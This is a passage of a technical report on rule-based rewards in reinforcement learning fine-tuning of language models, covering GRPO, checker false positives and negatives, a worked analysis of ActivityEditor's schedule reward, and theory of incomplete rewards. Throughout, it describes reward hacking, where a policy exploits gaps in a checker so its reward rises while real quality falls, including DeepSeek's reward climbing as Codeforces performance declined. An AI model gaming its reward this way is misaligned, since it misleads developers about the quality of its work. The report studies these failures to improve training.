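# Rule-based rewards in reinforcement learning fine-tuning: what programmatic checks miss and how models exploit them

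## How a program can grade a model during training

A rule-based reward is a score that a short, hand-written program gives to a language model's output during training, without a person or a second model judging it. The program may look for a pair of tags, add up the hours in a timetable, or compare a final answer with an answer key. The training algorithm then makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Since 2024 developers have trained models this way in mathematics and programming, and later in chemistry and in the simulation of people's daily movements. The approach suits tasks in which code can tell a right answer from a wrong one. In many other tasks, code can check only part of what makes an answer good. For example, it can check that a timetable fills 24 hours, but not whether anyone would follow it.

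A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model a *policy*, which means a rule that gives each possible output a probability. A *rollout* is one output sampled from the policy during training, and its *reward* is the score it receives. Training adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward rollouts more probable.

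Developers can fine-tune a model already trained on a large body of text in several ways, which Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, sorts by what judges the model's answers. Supervised fine-tuning has no judge, since the model imitates example answers. In preference tuning, the judge is another trained model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the judge is a program, such as a unit test or an exact-match comparison. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which kept the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback but replaced the learned reward model with a verification function. Supervised fine-tuning requires someone to write good answers beforehand, whereas RLVR only requires a program that can recognise a good answer when the model happens to produce one.

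### From rewards to updates

Most RLVR systems, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network about as large as the policy to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network. It samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt, scores each one, and measures every rollout against the rest of its group:

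```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
```

Here `r_i` is the reward of rollout *i* and `A_i` is its *advantage*, the number of standard deviations by which the reward is above or below the group's average. Training makes a rollout more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. The following examples use groups of four rollouts.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
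|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.25 | 0.433 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.99 | 0.9975 | 0.0043 | +0.58, +0.58, +0.58, −1.73 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

The rarer outcome in a group gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude. With pass-or-fail rewards, if a fraction *p* of the group passes, each pass has an advantage of √((1−p)/p) and each failure one of −√(p/(1−p)). Only differences within the group count, so a point that every rollout earns, such as one for correct layout, has no effect. Rewards of 2, 1, 1, 1 give the same advantages as 1, 0, 0, 0. The overall size of the differences doesn't matter either, so when three rollouts score 1 and the fourth scores 0.99, the fourth is pushed down as much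 as if it had scored 0. A minor term in a reward can therefore control training entirely once the major terms are equal across the group.

The update computes the ratio of each rollout's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that produced it. GRPO multiplies this ratio by the advantage and changes the weights to increase the product. Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio far from 1, typically below 0.8 or above 1.2. *Too Correct to Learn* (2026) points out that every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a timetable has nine sensible entries and one absurd entry, all ten therefore receive the same advantage, with no indication of which entry was at fault.

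The last term in the objective is the *KL penalty*, which discourages the model's output probabilities from moving away from those of the *reference policy*, a frozen copy of the model, usually from before this training. It is named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and a coefficient β sets its weight. *DeepSeekMath* used β = 0.04 and 64 rollouts per question, with scores from a learned reward model. The Chinese company DeepSeek later trained its reasoning model R1-Zero with β = 0.001 and 16 rollouts per question, and replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, omits the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway. The choice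 of whether to use the penalty, and at what weight, also affects which of several passing outputs stay common.

### When every rollout scores the same

In the last row of the table, the standard deviation is zero, so the formula would divide zero by zero. Implementations avoid this by setting the advantage to zero or adding a small constant to the denominator. Both methods make every advantage zero, whether the shared reward is high or low. A lemma in *ExTra* (2026) states that the reward-driven part of the objective is then constant and its gradient is zero, so only the KL penalty, if there is one, still acts on the policy.

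Groups with equal rewards become common as training succeeds. In *DAPO*, the share of prompts on which all rollouts were right kept rising during training. Narayanan, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, saw groups with equal rewards reach 90% of a batch. *DAPO* discards these groups and samples new prompts until the batch is full. This step was the last in its cumulative list of improvements and raised the score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. However, if nine groups in ten carry no signal, filling a batch this way takes about ten times as many attempts. The chemistry team instead kept a buffer of problems that had recently produced mixed results and drew part of each batch from it.

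*Saturation* is the state in which nearly all rollouts pass the checks, so the checks no longer separate good from bad. *Save Your Saturated Data* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models can still learn in that state by training them only on about 4,300 mathematics problems that a model had solved eight times out of eight. Plain GRPO raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 28.15 to 28.93 for a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 35.76 to 38.74 for one with 4 billion. The averages reached 31.53 and 41.22 when the policy was also prompted for deliberately wrong solutions and two of these were put into each group of eight. The larger model's sizable gain under plain GRPO probably arose because a model can solve a problem eight times in a row and still fail it later. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will fail at least once in about a third of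 all groups of eight, and those groups provide a training signal.

In mathematics, a saturated group wastes computation but does little other harm, because the answers are right. It does more harm when the program tests only part of what matters. Every timetable in a group can pass a test for gaps even if half of them are absurd, and the advantages will still be zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that scoring most of a group alike drives the advantages toward zero, however many of the rollouts were wrong.

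### What the program looks at

Rule-based rewards use three kinds of test, and a single reward often combines them. Each kind can be written in one line of pseudocode. In the second line, `s` is the schedule the program reads from the output, and each test on `s` returns 1 or 0.

```
format reward:    r = 1 if has_sections(output, "reasoning", "answer") else 0
validity checks:  r = (covers_24h(s) + no_gaps_or_overlaps(s) + durations_in_range(s)) / 3
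reference match:  r = 1 if final_answer(output) == recorded_answer else 0
```

A *format reward* scores an output for having the required tags or layout, regardless of content. In *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pick the better of two images, videos or answers. Their program gives one point if the output has both a reasoning section and an answer section, and adds a second point if the answer matches the recorded one. DeepSeek also added format and accuracy rewards, with equal weight. Narayanan and colleagues multiplied them, so a wrong answer in the right format scores zero. Suppose a group contains four wrong answers, two of which have the right tags. Under addition, the two with the right tags get an advantage of +1 and the other two get −1, so the policy learns layout. Under multiplication,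 all four score zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Addition therefore gives a weak model something to start from, but it also rewards layout on its own.

Validity checks test whether the output is self-consistent and stays within fixed bounds. Each is a *hard check*, a yes-or-no test that code can decide from the output. *Act-HiMotif* (2026), a paper on generating daily schedules, counts a schedule as valid if no two neighbouring episodes have the same activity, every episode has a positive duration, and the durations exactly fill the day. *Adopting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Molecular Generation* (Ouyang, Lan and Lin, 2026) lists comparable tests for molecules, such as whether the string describes a chemically valid structure or whether a standard formula for drug-likeness gives it at least 0.9 out of 1. None of these tests needs a correct answer to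 compare against.

A *reference-match term* compares part of the output with a recorded correct or observed answer. DeepSeek's mathematics data had 26,000 problems with known answers, and the model earned 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. For code, a suite of test cases compares what the submitted program returns with what it should return. The match can also be approximate. In one of the chemistry tasks, the model must work out a molecule's structure from its formula and some background on the organism that contains it. These clues don't determine a single answer, so the program accepts any molecule with a similarity of 0.7 or more to the true one.

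The reference match is the only one of the three kinds that uses information about the right output. It works best when there is only one right output. *Act-HiMotif* notes that the same personal profile can fit many plausible days, and a recorded diary shows just one of them. A program that rewards closeness to that diary gives a lower score to an equally plausible day that differs from it.

### How a checker goes wrong

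The program that accepts or rejects an output is called the *checker*, or verifier, and it can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is an output that the checker accepts although it fails the intended task, such as a sorting function that passes every test case but breaks on an empty list, which no test case includes. DeepSeek tried to limit false positives in part of its programming data. It had a language model write many test cases, used known correct solutions to remove faulty ones, and then selected the cases that exposed faults in known wrong solutions. The selected cases catch mistakes similar to those in the wrong solutions.

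A *false negative* is an output that the checker rejects even though it does the intended task. For example, if the answer key says 1/2 and the program compares characters, it rejects 0.5. Because mathematical answers come in so many forms, *DAPO* changed questions to have integer answers, which a program can compare reliably. Where the original answer had the form (a+√b)/c, a language model rewrote the question to ask for a+b+c.

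GRPO trains on false positives and false negatives as if they were correct grades. In a group with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0, a false positive gets the same advantage of +1 as a sound answer, and a false negative gets the same −1 as a real failure.

A separate distinction is between validity, which the code tests, and plausibility, which a user of the output wants. A schedule is *valid* if it satisfies the formal rules, for example by covering the day without gaps. It is *plausible* if a knowledgeable person would accept it as realistic and fit for its purpose. A schedule that has a retired person working long hours every day can be valid but implausible. This example comes from *ActivityEditor* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which uses all three kinds of test in its reward for daily schedules and separates "hard" from "soft" constraints in the same way.

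A developer can turn part of plausibility into a hard check, for example by writing a rule that forbids work for retired people. The chemistry team did something similar when it added a test for whether a proposed molecule could plausibly be made. But each rule covers only the case its author thought of, so a retired person who spends nine hours at the post office still passes.

A gap of this sort affects training only if the policy samples an output that falls into it. If some rollouts do, and they score better than the other rollouts in their group, GRPO makes them more common. The trained reward then rises while the intended quality stays flat or falls, which is called *reward hacking*.

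### Graders that are not programs

GRPO needs a number for each rollout and works the same way wherever the number comes from. One source is a *learned reward model*, a neural network trained on many labeled pairs of responses to predict which response in a pair is preferred. To train its reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek assembled 66,000 pairs, had another language model compare the responses in each pair four times, and averaged the results. The score reflects any patterns the network learned from those pairs, including accidental ones such as favoring long answers, so DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected responses similar in length.

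A *rubric judge* is a general language model that grades each output against written criteria. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the grading prompt contains one rubric item, worked examples with their correct grades, the conversation so far and the response. The judge is instructed to give a short justification and a whole-number level. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) puts a reward built from rubric scores into the same advantage formula that would be used for a program's verdict. Such a judge can assess plausibility, which a short program mostly cannot, but policies can learn to exploit the judge too.

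The phrase "rule-based reward" also has a second meaning. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an OpenAI method in which the rules are English sentences about a response, such as that it contains a short apology or that it uses judgmental language toward the user. A language model estimates the probability that each sentence is true, and the method adds a weighted sum of these estimates to the score from an ordinary learned reward model. This is closer to a rubric judge than to a program, and its reliability depends on the grader. On hand-labelled completions, average accuracy ranged from 44% for the smallest grader model to 94% for the largest. DeepSeek used "rule-based" for answer matching, compilers and tag checks. This report uses the term in that narrower sense, to mean that a fixed program computes the reward without a human rater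 or a learned judge.

### Why developers chose programs

The most obvious reason to grade with a program is that it needs no raters, no preference data and no graphics processor to hold a second large model. It can start scoring a rollout as soon as the policy produces it, although the scoring is not always fast. DeepSeek found that running code and matching answers took long enough that it scheduled this work to overlap with sampling more rollouts. A deterministic program also gives the same output the same score every time. Ouyang and colleagues call such rewards objective and reproducible, and according to the 2025 survey, they remove the subjectivity of human preferences.

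Good results were another reason for developers to use rule-based rewards. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a base model using only accuracy and format rewards, and the model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

*DeepSeek-R1* also argued that rule-based rewards are harder to exploit, which shaped practice in the following months. DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its reasoning tasks because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them took substantial resources. In one instance it documented, the reward climbed during training against the helpfulness model while performance on Codeforces, a programming contest site, declined. For the final version of R1, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps of the second reinforcement learning stage. *DAPO* also cited reward hacking as its reason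 for using a rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still lists the absence of reward-model error as the main advantage of RLVR, and says RLVR can fail only when an incorrect solution passes verification.

That exception is large because it includes every false positive. DeepSeek's evidence also concerned a learned model that failed under pressure, so it does not show how an incomplete program would fare under the same pressure. DeepSeek itself claimed less than people later came to believe. It said the method's success depended on a reliable verifier, named writing as a task for which one is hard to build, and left mathematical proofs out of the training data because their correctness was too difficult to determine.

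## What one reward function leaves out: a generator of daily schedules

Transport planners need large numbers of daily schedules because many traffic simulations start from one for each simulated resident. Household travel surveys are expensive, so planners have reason to generate schedules instead, which ActivityEditor does from personal profiles. Yang and colleagues published both its reward formulas and the rules they wanted its schedules to follow, so readers can compare the two line by line.

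### The system and its training

ActivityEditor generates daily schedules with two language models. The first, which stays fixed during training, drafts a schedule from a person's profile, which includes age, employment status and main activity. The second, called the editor, corrects the draft by adding, deleting, shifting or replacing activities. Each schedule lists activities of ten possible types, such as home, work and shopping, with their start and end times. The training data come from the 2017 US National Household Travel Survey, in which people reported their travel for one assigned day.

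The editor is a version of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and its training has two stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the larger model GPT-5.2 received a profile, a flawed draft and the schedule the person had actually recorded, and wrote a chain of reasoning leading from the draft to the recorded schedule. The editor learned to imitate this reasoning, which GPT-5.2 wrote already knowing the answer.

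The second stage uses GRPO, with 1,000 training steps and eight rollouts per profile. Its prompt asks for brief reasoning and a schedule that covers the day without gaps or overlaps. It contains no draft to correct and omits the list of plausibility rules from the first-stage prompt. Any pressure toward plausibility in this stage must therefore come mostly from the reward.

### The reward in full

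The reward is the sum of a format reward, a set of validity checks and a reference-match term:

```
R     = R_fmt + R_con + R_sim

R_fmt = 1     if the output has a thought block and a schedule block
        0.5   if it has only one of the two
        0     otherwise

R_con = (full + cont + dur) / 3

R_sim = 0.40 · Acc  +  0.10 · F1
      + 0.25 · (1 − JSD of activity types)
      + 0.25 · (1 − JSD of interval lengths)
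```

`R_fmt` depends only on the tags that mark the two blocks. In `R_con`, `full` is 1 if the activities cover the whole day, `cont` is 1 if there are no gaps or overlaps, and `dur` is 1 if every activity lasts a realistic time.

`R_sim` compares the schedule with the one that the person recorded. `Acc` is the share of the day on which the two agree. `F1` is computed for each type of activity and then averaged over the types. For shopping, it combines the share of generated shopping time that matches the record with the share of recorded shopping time that the schedule reproduces. The last two terms use the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how far apart two probability distributions P and Q are:

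```
JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M),   where M = (P + Q) / 2
```

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With logarithms in base 2, the JSD is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. One of the two terms compares how the schedules divide the day among types of activity, and the other compares how long their activities last.

The highest possible total is 3. Failing one check in `R_con` subtracts a third of a point, while an hour spent on the wrong activity lowers the accuracy term by only 0.017. One failed check therefore subtracts as much as 20 wrong hours do in that term.

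### Stated rules that the checks omit

The table compares Yang and colleagues' hard constraints on structure and soft constraints on realism with the tests in `R_con`.

| Stated rule | Class in the paper | Test in R_con |
|---|---|---|
| Activities cover all 24 hours | hard | yes |
| Activities do not overlap | hard | yes |
| The day starts and ends at home | hard | none |
| Neighbouring activities differ in type | hard | none |
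| Each activity lasts a realistic time | soft | yes, with unstated limits |
| Activities fit the person's profile | soft | none |
| The day avoids rapid switching between activities | soft | none, unless a minimum duration prevents it |

The paper classifies two of the untested rules as hard constraints, and a programmer could test each in about one line, so the limits of code don't explain their absence. However, a check for the rule about home would reject the real schedule of a nurse on a night shift, who is at work at midnight. Rapid switching is also easy to test, for example by counting activities. Fit to the profile is harder to test because a profile has 12 features and few combinations of them rule out an activity.

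The paper says its duration test keeps each duration within "a realistic physiological range" but doesn't give the limits or say whether they differ by activity. If one range applies to all activities, it must be wide enough to allow a long night at home. It would then also allow a half-day school drop-off, which the paper gives as an example of an unrealistic duration.

The reference match can make up for some of these omissions. Most people's recorded days start and end at home, and few retired people record a day of work, so a schedule that breaks these rules will usually resemble the record less. But the penalty depends on how much time is wrong, so an absurd activity incurs only a small penalty if it is brief.

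No part of the reward depends on what the thought block says. The model could write that the person is retired and needs no commute, then schedule eight hours of work, and the contradiction would not change the score. In the paper's case study, the draft schedule for a mother with a full-time professional job contained overlapping activities. The editor infers an evening work session from her occupation and a shopping trip from her being a mother. Her recorded day did include both, and the edited schedule matches it in 91 of 96 quarter-hours. The stated reasons are weak, since most professionals do not return to work after shopping, but only the match with the record affects the reward.

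### Four days for one retired person

A constructed example shows how the parts of the reward combine. Suppose a retired person recorded a day at home with one shopping trip, from 10:00 to 11:00. The policy samples three other schedules for the same profile:

- X: at home all day.
- Y: at home, except for shopping from 14:00 to 15:30.
- Z: at home, except for work from 08:00 to 16:00.

X and Y are ordinary days for a retired person, and Z is not. All three have the right tags and pass every check, assuming the duration limits allow 24 hours at home. Each therefore earns 2 points before the comparison with the record.

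The calculation below uses base-2 logarithms, averages F1 over the activities that occur in either schedule, measures each activity's share by time, and compares exact interval lengths.

| Schedule | Acc | F1 | 1 − JSD, types | 1 − JSD, lengths | R_sim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, home all day | 0.958 | 0.489 | 0.979 | 0 | 0.677 | 2.677 |
| Y, afternoon shopping | 0.896 | 0.473 | 0.998 | 0 | 0.655 | 2.655 |
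| Z, eight hours of work | 0.667 | 0.274 | 0.794 | 0 | 0.492 | 2.492 |

X scores higher than Y even though X leaves out the shopping trip. X differs from the record only for the hour of that trip. Y differs for two and a half hours, because it misses the recorded trip and adds 90 minutes of shopping while the person was at home. Y also gets no credit for interval lengths, because none of its stretches (14, 1.5 and 8.5 hours) matches the length of a recorded one (10, 1 and 13 hours).

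X and Y differ in reward by only 0.022, but the size of the gap doesn't affect the advantages GRPO assigns. In a group of eight rollouts with four copies of each, every X gets an advantage of +1 and every Y gets −1, so training favors staying at home over the outing.

Z correctly ranks last, so the reference match penalizes implausible employment in this case, but Z still scores 83% of the maximum. If Y had a 15-minute gap before the shopping trip, it would fail at least one check and score about 2.3 at most, less than Z. The reward function would then penalize a small timing error in a sensible schedule more than a full day of work for a retired person.

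A fourth schedule gets only the length of the trip right. Shopping from 14:00 to 15:00 scores 0.75 on `R_sim`, more than X, because one of its three interval lengths now matches the record. Shopping from 03:00 to 04:00 also scores 0.75, because both trips last an hour, both miss the recorded hour completely, and nothing else about their timing enters the formula. A shopping trip in the middle of the night therefore scores higher than a day at home or a 90-minute trip in the afternoon.

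Half the weight in `R_sim` goes to distributions that ignore the time of day and the order of activities. *Act-HiMotif* reports a related problem with a simpler version of its generator, which produced the whole schedule in one step. In regions absent from the training data, this version matched the observed durations better than the full system did, but it did worse on start times, the mix of activities through the day and the transitions between activities.

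### How far the ranking depends on the details

The formulas leave several details open, and some of them decide whether X or Y comes first.

| Way of computing R_sim | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Activity shares by number of episodes instead of time | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Interval lengths in one-hour bins | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Square root of each divergence | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.43 |

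Z comes last in every row. Y scores higher if the program counts episodes instead of hours, because it has the same number of home and shopping episodes as the record. With one-hour bins, Y's 90-minute trip falls into the same bin as the recorded 60-minute trip. The assumptions in the first row seem most likely, because the paper's evaluation metrics measure activity shares by time and interval lengths in quarter-hours. Using quarter-hours gives the same result here as using exact lengths.

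The last row reflects an easy programming mistake. In *Generating Individual Travel Diaries Using Large Language Models*, Golrokh Amin, Rhoads and colleagues (2025) point out that the relevant function in the Python library SciPy returns the square root of the divergence, so they square it before use. They also warn that the measure is sensitive to the choice of bins and may be unstable when a distribution comes from a single diary. A reward computed from one schedule and one record has this weakness.

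The duration limits matter more than any of these choices. If the longest permitted activity were shorter than 24 hours, X would fail the duration test and drop to 2.34, below the retired person's day of work. But *Act-HiMotif* reports that home-only days make up 19.1% of all person-days in the same survey, so a tighter limit would wrongly fail almost a fifth of real days.

### What the experiments measured

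Yang and colleagues evaluated ActivityEditor with 12 metrics, all of which measure similarity to the survey's diaries. Their results tables report three: accuracy, the mismatch in activity durations, and the mismatch in how people divide their time among activities. The table below shows the first two before and after GRPO, for the Qwen editor and a second editor based on Meta's LLaMA3.1-8B. Higher accuracy and lower duration mismatch are better.

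| Trained on, tested on | Qwen accuracy | Qwen duration mismatch | LLaMA accuracy | LLaMA duration mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, California | 0.753 → 0.761 | 0.231 → 0.202 | 0.724 → 0.732 | 0.214 → 0.248 |
| California, Arizona | 0.745 → 0.768 | 0.239 → 0.215 | 0.689 → 0.720 | 0.256 → 0.260 |
| California, Georgia | 0.708 → 0.736 | 0.248 → 0.229 | 0.632 → 0.681 | 0.253 → 0.276 |
| California, Oklahoma | 0.714 → 0.743 | 0.241 → 0.223 | 0.650 → 0.690 | 0.227 → 0.268 |
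| Arizona, California | 0.699 → 0.721 | 0.214 → 0.191 | 0.653 → 0.671 | 0.228 → 0.233 |

GRPO raised the Qwen editor's accuracy by 0.8 to 2.9 percentage points. This is modest next to the whole system's gain, since Qwen without fine-tuning reached 55% in California. The gain over supervised fine-tuning also shrank in Georgia and Oklahoma when the model was trained and tested in the same state. The paper attributes this to a severe shortage of data in those states. That explanation fits Oklahoma, which has roughly 3,100 records of time at home, better than it fits Georgia, which has over 25,000, far more than Arizona's 6,900.

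All three reported metrics also have a counterpart in `R_sim`. Better scores on them show that GRPO improved the qualities it rewarded, on people outside the training set, but are weak evidence about qualities that the reward omits. They also don't show whether the checks in `R_con` contributed anything. Supervised fine-tuning had already taught the editor to produce tagged, complete schedules. If nearly all rollouts passed from the start, `R_fmt` and `R_con` contributed almost nothing. The paper compares training stages, and it compares one-agent with two-agent designs, but it has no experiment that removes a part of the reward.

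Yang and colleagues nevertheless credit GRPO with resolving time conflicts that remained after supervised fine-tuning. None of the 12 metrics is a violation rate, so readers cannot confirm this from the published numbers. The evaluation also converts every schedule into 96 quarter-hour slots and assigns each slot the activity that fills most of it. This would hide overlaps, because each slot keeps only one activity.

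The LLaMA editor's duration mismatch grew in all five comparisons, even though matching durations makes up a quarter of `R_sim`. This is possibly because the reward compares one schedule with one diary, while the metric pools the durations of everyone in the test set. A policy can get closer to individual diaries on average and still produce the wrong mix of durations. The paper does not test this explanation. It also reports averages over three runs without their spread, so chance may account for the smaller differences.

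The paper reports no case in which the policy exploited the reward. The omissions are visible in the formulas, but it is unknown whether training led the editor to exploit them.

### Patterns across a population

The survey *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) distinguishes planning an itinerary, which requires one feasible plan for one user, from generating synthetic movement data, whose distribution should match key properties of real data. A planner who wants to know how crowded a bus will be needs the synthetic data. A set of schedules can fail to match those properties even if every schedule in it is plausible.

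The generator has to match a wide variety of schedules. *Act-HiMotif* counted 20,425 different activity sequences in the survey's 264,234 person-days, and 90.5% of these sequences occurred five times or fewer. A generator that produced only the common sequences would pass every check on individual schedules.

A reward for resembling one diary can even favor such a generator. Suppose ten retired people share the same profile. Six of them stayed at home all day, and four went shopping from 10:00 to 11:00. A generator that draws each person's day at random from this mix gets an average `R_sim` of 0.845. A generator that always produces a day at home removes every shopping trip from the population but gets 0.871, because it matches six people exactly and is wrong about only one hour for the other four.

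*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes the general effect as mode collapse, in which training on expected reward alone concentrates a policy on a few high-scoring responses and suppresses others that are equally valid. ActivityEditor's results show no sign of severe collapse. After GRPO, the Qwen editor's division of time among activities moved slightly closer to the survey's in all five comparisons, whereas a strong drift toward staying at home would probably have moved it away. A milder loss of variety could still have occurred, but the results tables omit the metric best suited to detecting it, which treats each complete day as a single item and compares how often each one occurs.

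Language models can also produce too little variety without any such training. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) found that when a model plays each member of a population independently, the simulated people cluster on the model's default answer instead of spreading across the range of real responses, to a degree that depends on the scenario. The paper compared two ways of using a model and did not claim that either matched the real world. A policy may therefore have too narrow a range of behavior before reinforcement learning begins.

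In *Empirical Grounding Improves the Realism of LLM Agents Simulating Human Behavior*, Xia, Kuang and Hu (2026) compared simulated routines with data on real people. Their baseline agents chose activities by reasoning about general needs. Each decision was coherent, but simulated employed adults without a disability spent much of the day on sleep and other biological needs and almost no time working. The average correlation with real activity patterns rose from 0.528 to 0.912 when the researchers gave the agents demographic profiles and typical routines from a national time-use survey.

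That test partly measured whether the agents kept to routines they had been given. A stricter test used a household survey that had not been used to set up the agents, taken from a heatwave in Philadelphia in July 2024. The correlation was 0.349 for the baseline and 0.836 for the agents with survey data. The agents with survey data still showed only 46.4% of the change in behavior that the heat had caused. Checking schedules one at a time would have caught neither the missing work nor the weak response to heat, because an employed person could plausibly have a day off, and anyone could plausibly keep to a normal routine in hot weather.

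Timing can go wrong in the same way. *CityReal* (2026) compared trips per hour in several simulators with data from a real city and found that one of them, MobileCity, produced unrealistically sharp commuting peaks. Leaving for work at eight is normal for any one person, so the error appears only when a program counts how many people leave at that time.

The clearest evidence that diaries can have the right structure without being realistic comes from a generator that uses no reward. *Masked Diffusion for Travel Diaries Synthesis* (Jutras-Dubé, Zaman and colleagues, 2026) describes DiaryBridge, which fills in a whole household's travel diary. One version first fixes the number of vehicles, people and trips and then fills in only those entries, so the counts always agree with the records. Even when given the real number of trips, this version assigned 10.5% of work trips to people without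 jobs, compared with 2.8% in the survey. When it also had to generate the number of trips, it produced 2.31 per person instead of 3.42.

Because the real figure is 2.8% rather than zero, a hard check that banned work trips for people without jobs would reject some diaries that real people filled in.

An older statistical method in the same study, a Bayesian network, had no structural errors on any of the three measures. Yet it gave driving trips to 69.7% of households without a car, although no such household in the survey sample had any. A second version of DiaryBridge, which did not enforce the counts, had structural errors in 13.6% of households but matched the survey better on most population measures. Its error in the number and type of trips was 28.7%, compared with 37.4% for the version with no structural errors. However, with trip counts fixed, the second version did worse on average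 at matching trip purposes to employment, and its results varied widely between runs.

Some errors appear only when two people's schedules are compared. If a child's diary says that a parent drove them to school, the parent's diary should contain the same trip. Jutras-Dubé and colleagues hid one household member's trips and tested whether DiaryBridge could restore the ones that other members had reported sharing. It recovered 18.5% of them without access to the others' trips and 82.1% with access. ActivityEditor's reward scores each person's schedule separately, so a family could still receive the full validity score when its members' schedules contradict each other.

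Scores for individuals and for populations can also rank the same generators differently. Golrokh Amin and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to write travel diaries for 2,143 invented residents of Connecticut, and compared them with diaries from conventional statistical models fitted to a local survey. The program that processed Llama's output checked that each trip had five fields, but not their content. The conventional models did better on the number of trips when the researchers compared each diary with those of similar real people, but Llama did better when they pooled all the diaries and compared the distributions. Errors in individual diaries can cancel out in a pool, so a good population score does not guarantee plausible individual diaries either.

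Their individual score compares a diary with a group of at least ten similar people, which avoids treating one recorded day as the only right answer. They suggest that it could also serve as feedback for training a model. As a reward, however, it would give a day at home no credit for its number of trips, even though such days are among the most common in the national survey. That part of the score falls as a diary's trip count moves away from the group's average, and it reaches zero when there are no trips. `R_sim` has the opposite problem, since it can favor staying at home over a plausible outing.

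## What theory predicts when a reward covers part of the goal

Yang and colleagues' experiments don't show whether training exploited the gaps in their reward for daily schedules. Theory can narrow the possibilities by giving conditions under which quality falls while the reward rises. Some of these conditions concern the reward alone, while others depend on what the model was likely to write before training, which matters a great deal for yes-or-no checks.

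### Attributes that compete for the same resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values L attributes of the world and an optimizer whose reward depends on only J of them, where J < L. The person's utility U rises with every attribute. A state s is possible when C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so more of one leaves less room for the rest. Each attribute has a minimum value, and the optimizer moves gradually through possible states toward the highest reward available.

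Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the optimizer could lower it slightly, use the freed room to raise a rewarded attribute, and get more reward, so the process would not have settled.

A minimum can be harmless if it is high enough, so a second theorem gives the condition for serious harm. The condition is that, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means that no attribute can grow or shrink without limit within the set. If this is true, any fixed incomplete reward eventually drives utility below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds. The condition is typically met because of diminishing returns. Under some technical assumptions, it holds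 if the utility gained per unit of resource shrinks toward zero as an attribute grows.

Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a total of 18, and the reward covers only revenue and engagement. Optimization can help at first, since moving to 5 on all four gives a total of 20, the highest possible. But the reward is highest when revenue and engagement are at 7.07 each and the other two are at zero, which gives a total of 14.1, lower than at the start.

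This theorem applies less directly to a yes-or-no check because it assumes that the reward keeps rising with each rewarded attribute. A test for gaps adds no further reward once a schedule has no gaps. Graded terms, such as similarity to a diary, fit the assumption better because a policy can nearly always improve on them. The theorem also assumes that the omitted attribute competes with a rewarded one. A plausible schedule takes up no more hours than an implausible one, so a policy can produce a schedule that is plausible and satisfies the checks. Competition is more likely where outputs have a length limit and the policy is rewarded for something that uses up the space.

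Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when an incomplete reward helps. If the optimizer leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen reward is a gain in utility. Small gains are also safe if the reward covers the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource, and the optimizer reduces other attributes only when the resource limit requires it. The person must then revise the reward or stop the optimizer when other attributes start to add more utility per unit. A KL penalty is a cruder safeguard, since it limits changes in the output probabilities regardless of which attributes those changes affect.

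### When a reward can be hacked at all

A more general approach drops the resource constraint and compares how two rewards rank policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write J₁(π) for a policy's average intended reward and J₂(π) for its average trained reward. The two rewards are *hackable* relative to a set of policies if the set contains a π and a π′ such that

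```
J₁(π) < J₁(π′)   and   J₂(π) > J₂(π′)
```

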